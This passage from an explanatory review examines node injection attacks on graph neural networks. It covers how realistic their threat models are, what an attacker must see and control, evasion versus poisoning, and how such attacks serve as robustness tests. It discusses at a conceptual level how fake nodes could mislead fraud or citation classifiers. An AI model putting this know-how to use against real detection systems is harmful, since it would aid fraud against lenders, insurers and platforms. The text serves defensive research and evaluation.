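Its threat model is also less realistic than it looks. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, but scores each candidate by querying the model on a graph that already contains it. On a live service, that would mean posting and deleting many trial nodes. Copied features make the nodes look ordinary, but the corresponding text would also be copied, and a platform can search for duplicates. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not control links and text in some applications.

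### Seeing the graph and reaching the model

Citation graphs are public, and Wang, Nie and colleagues assume that an attacker can also crawl a social network. But the incentive to cheat is often stronger where the graph is private. Wang, Luo and colleagues give the example of criminals who raise their credit scores by connecting to people with good credit. Only the lender sees that whole graph, just as only an insurer sees the whole graph of its claims.

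Even GA2C's attacker, who has no labels, sees the feature matrix, which the defender's processing produced. *S-GAP*, from October 2026, still gives the attacker the whole clean graph and the training labels, though no access to the victim model. An attacker with one target needs less information, as Nettack's direct attacks showed, whereas TDGIA needs the degree of every target to rank them.

The fake nodes must also be in place when the model runs. For an evasion attack, the system has to classify the target again after the injection. For a poisoning attack, the nodes have to stay in the graph until the model is next trained. Fang and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic than evasion, and harder because the model is retrained. An outside attacker may not know which kind of system they face or when it updates.

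The graph keeps growing after an attack is calculated. In the averaging example with one neighbour at +1, a single injected node at −4 flips the target's prediction. If three honest neighbours at +1 arrive before the model runs, the mean becomes (5 − 4)/6 = 0.17 and the prediction flips back. Attacks calculated on a snapshot therefore need a margin to allow for new neighbours.

Some services accept fake records without much checking. Google Scholar kept counting a fictional author's citations even after a preprint server had removed the papers that contained them.

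### Attacks on deployed systems

There seems to be no public record of anyone using a node injection algorithm against a deployed GNN. Choi and colleagues simulated their gangs on data about spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, and Wang, Nie and colleagues used two published datasets. The Google Scholar experiments were run on a live service, but they inflated a citation count and did not mislead a classifier. The lack of a public record is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since fraudsters and companies with broken detectors have little reason to publish.

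Fake accounts, reviews and papers exist, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes opponents in fraud detection and security as actively adapting. Nobody has documented an attacker who optimises features and edges against a GNN, but an attacker may not need to. In the GRAPHTEXTACK experiments, the simple baseline did between 43% and 74% as much damage as the full attack, so ordinary spam could lower a GNN's accuracy even if the spammer doesn't know the GNN exists.

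### Attacks as a measure of robustness

Many researchers would reply that an impractical attack is still useful because it shows how far a model's accuracy can fall, and a defender who prepares for the worst case is also prepared for weaker attackers. Foth and colleagues take this view, arguing that realistic estimates of robustness require attacks adapted to the model, and they use those attacks for training. The results of Hou and colleagues support their argument. The model that reads outgoing links looked perfectly robust when tested only with attacks built on a standard GCN, but an attack on the model itself cut its accuracy to 10.5%.

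The worst case still depends on what the test lets the attacker do. Papers that nobody cites cannot mislead that same model after training. It would therefore rank above a network that ignores edges in a test of uncited fake papers, but below that network in a test that lets the attacker rewrite other people's references. The first ranking is the useful one for someone who runs a citation service, and relying on the second could lead them to reject a good model.

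Certified defences are less sensitive to this problem. A proof that covers every possible vector and link within a budget also covers an attacker who has to write a readable abstract. Generous assumptions about the attacker make the guarantee weaker than necessary, but they don't make it false. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes that certificates so far cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets. Attack success rates carry over less well, so G-NIA's 99.90% on Reddit is little evidence of how an attacker who has to write an actual post would do.
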